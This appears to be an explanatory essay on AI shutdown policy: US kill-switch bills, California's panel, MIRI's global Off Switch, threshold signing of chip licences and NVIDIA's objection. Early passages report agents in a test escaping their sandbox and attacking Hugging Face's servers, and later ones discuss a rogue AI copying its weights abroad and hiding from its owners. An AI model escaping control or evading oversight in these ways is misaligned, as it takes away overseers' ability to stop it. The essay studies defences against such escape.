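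Including concealment is a good idea because officials would not have to wait for damage, but they would still have to find out about the concealment. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. A victim might alert officials sooner, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed the break-in.

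The bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident must happen outside structured testing to count under the bill, and that the bill concerns systems offered to outsiders. The July attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents were loose on another company's servers, but the bill does not settle the question.

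Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July as a response to the attack, but most of it must already have existed. The published draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that the agents were its own. The bill may miss the research computers, which OpenAI's Control Room currently covers. An amendment covering tests that escape their sandbox would close this gap.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would allow earlier action. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would be useful against an AI that was preparing to copy itself elsewhere, since an order given after it had finished could come too late. But officials would find it harder to prove that something was about to happen than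 to prove that it already had, and a company would have more reason to dispute their claim.

### Copies that the company does not control

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act goes to a company, which can shut down only the systems it can access. Rep. Ted Lieu says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He calls them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like after release, but he has not ruled out including them later in an alert system.

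The same difficulty arises if an AI obtains its own weights without permission. That would count as a loss of control, and the secretary could order the developer to shut down its service, but the order would not stop a copy already running on rented accelerators in another country. The bill also does not let the secretary order the cloud company that owns those accelerators to act, unless that company also counts as the covered entity behind the incident.

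The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is aimed more at finding such copies. It would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents, with guidelines on tracking them and checking who built them. Good records would help a business find an agent it had lost track of, but they would be less useful for finding an AI that was hiding from its owners, because it would be unlikely to register itself.

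### Leaving the decision to the company

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has a simpler proposal. His AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and companies would decide when to use it. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September 2026, according to ITPro.

The company operates the switch under both approaches, but they differ when it doesn't want to use it. Kennedy's bill would let a company keep a dangerous AI running, the choice Vermeer called rational, whereas Lieu's would let the government overrule the company. On the other hand, a company knows its own model better than Homeland Security does, and it can act without convincing three government departments.

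In describing his bill, Kennedy does not explain what would happen to copies of a model outside the company's control. A switch in the company's servers would not affect them. Someone who had downloaded the weights could also remove a switch built into the software around the model.

Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, objected that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The thresholds in Lieu's bill mostly address his objection. A company that makes software for doctors would not have to build a kill switch, but its product could still stop working if it depended on a model that the government ordered shut down.

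### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass his by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Paul blocked it. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself, which appears to have gone no further.

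Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. He wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

The bill may have better prospects in the new Congress. Democrats won control of both chambers, and House Democrats have elected Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax and dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone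 votes, so supporters would need a good number of Republicans.

### California's panel

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that sets up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced AI and study how to build one, according to The Indian Express (2026). The order does not require a kill switch, so it does not yet affect any copy of any model.

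Two years earlier, in 2024, Newsom vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping a model's training, the model itself and altered versions of it, but only where the developer controlled them. Legislators had evidently seen the problem of outside copies and decided not to make developers responsible for them. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Lieu's bill sets a similar threshold at $100 million of computing, though its annual updates would let officials take account of cheaper models that prove just as capable.

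Congress might also limit what California can do. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include requiring an off-switch, but requiring outsiders to test one might count as an audit. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary on 19 November in which states could keep more protective laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's text had not yet changed to match.

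### An Off Switch for a whole industry

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt dangerous AI work on demand. Using it would begin a Halt, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher think the Halt might last decades.

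Proponents of the Off Switch distinguish having it from using it. They argue that people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous could still agree that humanity should be able to stop if it decides to. The monitoring needed for the switch would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats.

That is a reasonable argument for preparing early, since nobody could set up inspections of the world's data centres in the week they were needed. But even if nobody ever called a Halt, governments would learn from these preparations who had powerful chips and what they were doing with them, and some would use that knowledge against rivals or critics. Barnett and Scher's risk ratings, which are their own judgements, reflect part of this worry. They give their preferred plan a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order.

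Unlike the American bills, the plan could in principle reach copies outside a developer's control, because it works through the world's supply of chips rather than through one company. But it would still depend on knowing where the chips were. It is also mainly meant to prevent a dangerous AI from being built, and a ban on new training would not by itself find a copy that had already escaped.

The paper is a research agenda of about 400 questions, and the hardest parts of the design are still unresolved. Barnett and Scher ask how to get governments and companies to agree to the Off Switch, which features it needs, what an emergency plan should contain, and how inspectors could tell that a known data centre was not secretly breaking a Halt. They also ask how much computing power frontier AI will need. If the amount falls far enough, inspectors will have to watch many more sites, and much smaller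 ones. They ask, too, what means of control exist besides chips and security. A Halt that relied on chips alone would fail against anyone with a hidden stockpile.

### Three keys out of five

A licensing scheme for chips would turn these political questions into a practical one about who keeps the private key that signs the licences. If one office held that key, a thief who copied it could license any chip, including those running a rogue AI. If a fire destroyed the only copy, nobody could sign new licences, and every chip would eventually stop.

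The usual remedy is to divide the key. Suppose five organisations each hold a share, and any three can sign a licence together. The best-known way to do this, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Let the key be 7 and the curve be

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five organisations receive the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so any three organisations can work out that it crosses x = 0 at a height of 7. Two points are not enough, because a curve can pass through both and cross x = 0 at any height. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that gives two shareholders no hint of the answer.)

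With Shamir's method, the holders must reassemble the key before they can use it, and a thief could steal it at that moment. Newer methods, called threshold signatures, let three holders produce a signature without assembling the key. Some of these methods produce signatures that the chip can check in the same way as ordinary ones, so its checking circuit doesn't need to change.

Two stolen shares therefore cannot authorise anything. But if three shares are lost, or three holders refuse to sign, the remaining two cannot issue a licence either. Every chip then stops when its last licence runs out. Other rules for five holders trade one danger for the other:

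| Signatures needed | Stolen shares that can keep chips running | Lost or withheld shares that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, so if a thief needs one more share, a stoppage takes one fewer. The voting rule for the seven administrators in the *Guillotine* proposal involves a similar trade-off.

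Dividing the key gives good protection against ordinary accidents. If each of the five shares has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three is about one in 100,000. But if all five organisations keep their shares in the same make of device, all five shares could be lost to the same fault.

A real example is the master signing key for the root of the domain name system, which helps computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, uses the key at ceremonies with several keyholders present. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one ceremony by four days. The delay didn't disrupt the internet because ICANN prepares signatures months ahead. Chip licences could also be issued in advance to cover delays, but stored licences would also let a rogue AI keep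 running.

Criminals could cause a stoppage without stealing any shares. They could use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to keep three of the five offices from signing. The first chips would stop within hours if licences lasted one day, but the offices would have weeks to recover if licences lasted 30 days. Longer licences therefore make blackmail harder, though they also make a stop slower.

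A shutdown ordered for political reasons could look legitimate. If three of the five holders were agencies of the same government, that government could refuse to license a rival's chips and call it a safety measure. If the holders were five different governments, no single one could do this, but any three could do it together. The same rule could also block a shutdown in a real emergency, since three governments that kept signing licenses could overrule two that wanted to stop.

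One compromise would require every chip to have two approvals to keep running, one from the country it is in and one from three of the five international holders. Each country could stop the chips on its own territory, and the international group could stop them everywhere. The extra approval would add another way for chips to stop by accident.

If thieves did get three shares, replacing them would be difficult in Petrie's design, because the old public key is part of the chip's wiring. A manufacturer could include a spare public key, with the shares of its private key locked away until needed, and a way to retire the first key. Both would have to be in the design before the chips went on sale.

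### NVIDIA's objection

In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and some American lawmakers wanted AI chips to report their location. Reber denied that NVIDIA's chips had kill switches and argued that they never should. He wrote that attackers could exploit a permanent control that the owner cannot remove, and that such a control would damage trust in American technology. He contrasted this with the feature for wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses and controls.

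His historical example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that let the government unscramble messages using stored keys. The government split each key between two agencies, so control was shared. A researcher found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and few people wanted to buy the chip.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can turn off, but the argument still deserves an answer. Part of it is about secrecy. A licensing scheme with a published design would not be a secret backdoor, and outsiders could check the circuits for mistakes before anyone relied on them. The rest is about the danger of concentrating power, which dividing the key reduces but does not remove. Splitting the Clipper chip's keys between two agencies did not prevent its failure,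 because the flaw was in the chip itself.

NVIDIA's later product, Sentry, fits Reber's distinction because the data centre's operator controls it. This avoids giving a foreign government a switch, but it leaves nobody else able to act if the operator won't.

### Who can switch off another country's AI?

Governments outside the United States might worry about American shutdown orders. They had no say in the Anthropic order of June 2026, after which customers everywhere lost the two models. An order under Lieu's bill could have the same reach, because the bill doesn't limit shutdowns to American users.

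Foreign customers could avoid American shutdown orders by running open-weight models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, on their own machines. US officials were already debating in the summer of 2026 whether to restrict such models. A switch that foreigners distrusted could therefore push them towards the models that are hardest to stop. Licences on the chips would allow those models to be stopped too, but only if other countries agreed to buy chips that somebody else could disable.

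Giving those countries a share of the key is the most direct answer. They would know that Washington could not act alone, and they would have some power to stop a dangerous system. But they would have to trust the other holders, which rival governments may find hard in the emergencies the scheme is meant for.

Limits on scope might be easier to agree on. Governments could require licences only for chips in large data centres, leaving out those in laptops, cars and small businesses. They could also give each region its own key, so that a mistake or theft in one region wouldn't shut down the others. Stopping chips worldwide would then require every region to agree. A rogue AI would have more time to move while the regions negotiated, but many governments may join only on these terms.

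### Services that depend on the AI

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight if the model disappeared. The Indian Express adds that a sudden shutdown could spread through power grids and financial systems, which depend heavily on one another, and that attackers might take over a software switch and use it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies have the most to lose because they often depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

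Lieu's bill partly accounts for this. The department would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and it could require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is the quickest replacement because it accepts similar requests, but it may share the fault that caused the shutdown.

Guccione advises businesses to list the models they use, the processes that depend on them and the data those models can reach. Barlet recommends having a second provider. He also thinks clear rules could make companies more willing to adopt AI, since uncertainty deters them more than regulation does. He may be right about American businesses, which would at least know who could shut down their supplier and on what grounds.

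A plan like this needs a rehearsal. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could switch to its second provider for a day and see what breaks. Keyholders could let the licences for a small group of chips expire and time how long it takes to restore them. The second provider would be enough if the government shut down only one company's model. If all licensed chips were stopped, the second provider's chips would halt too, and the hospital would need enough radiologists to read the scans without AI.
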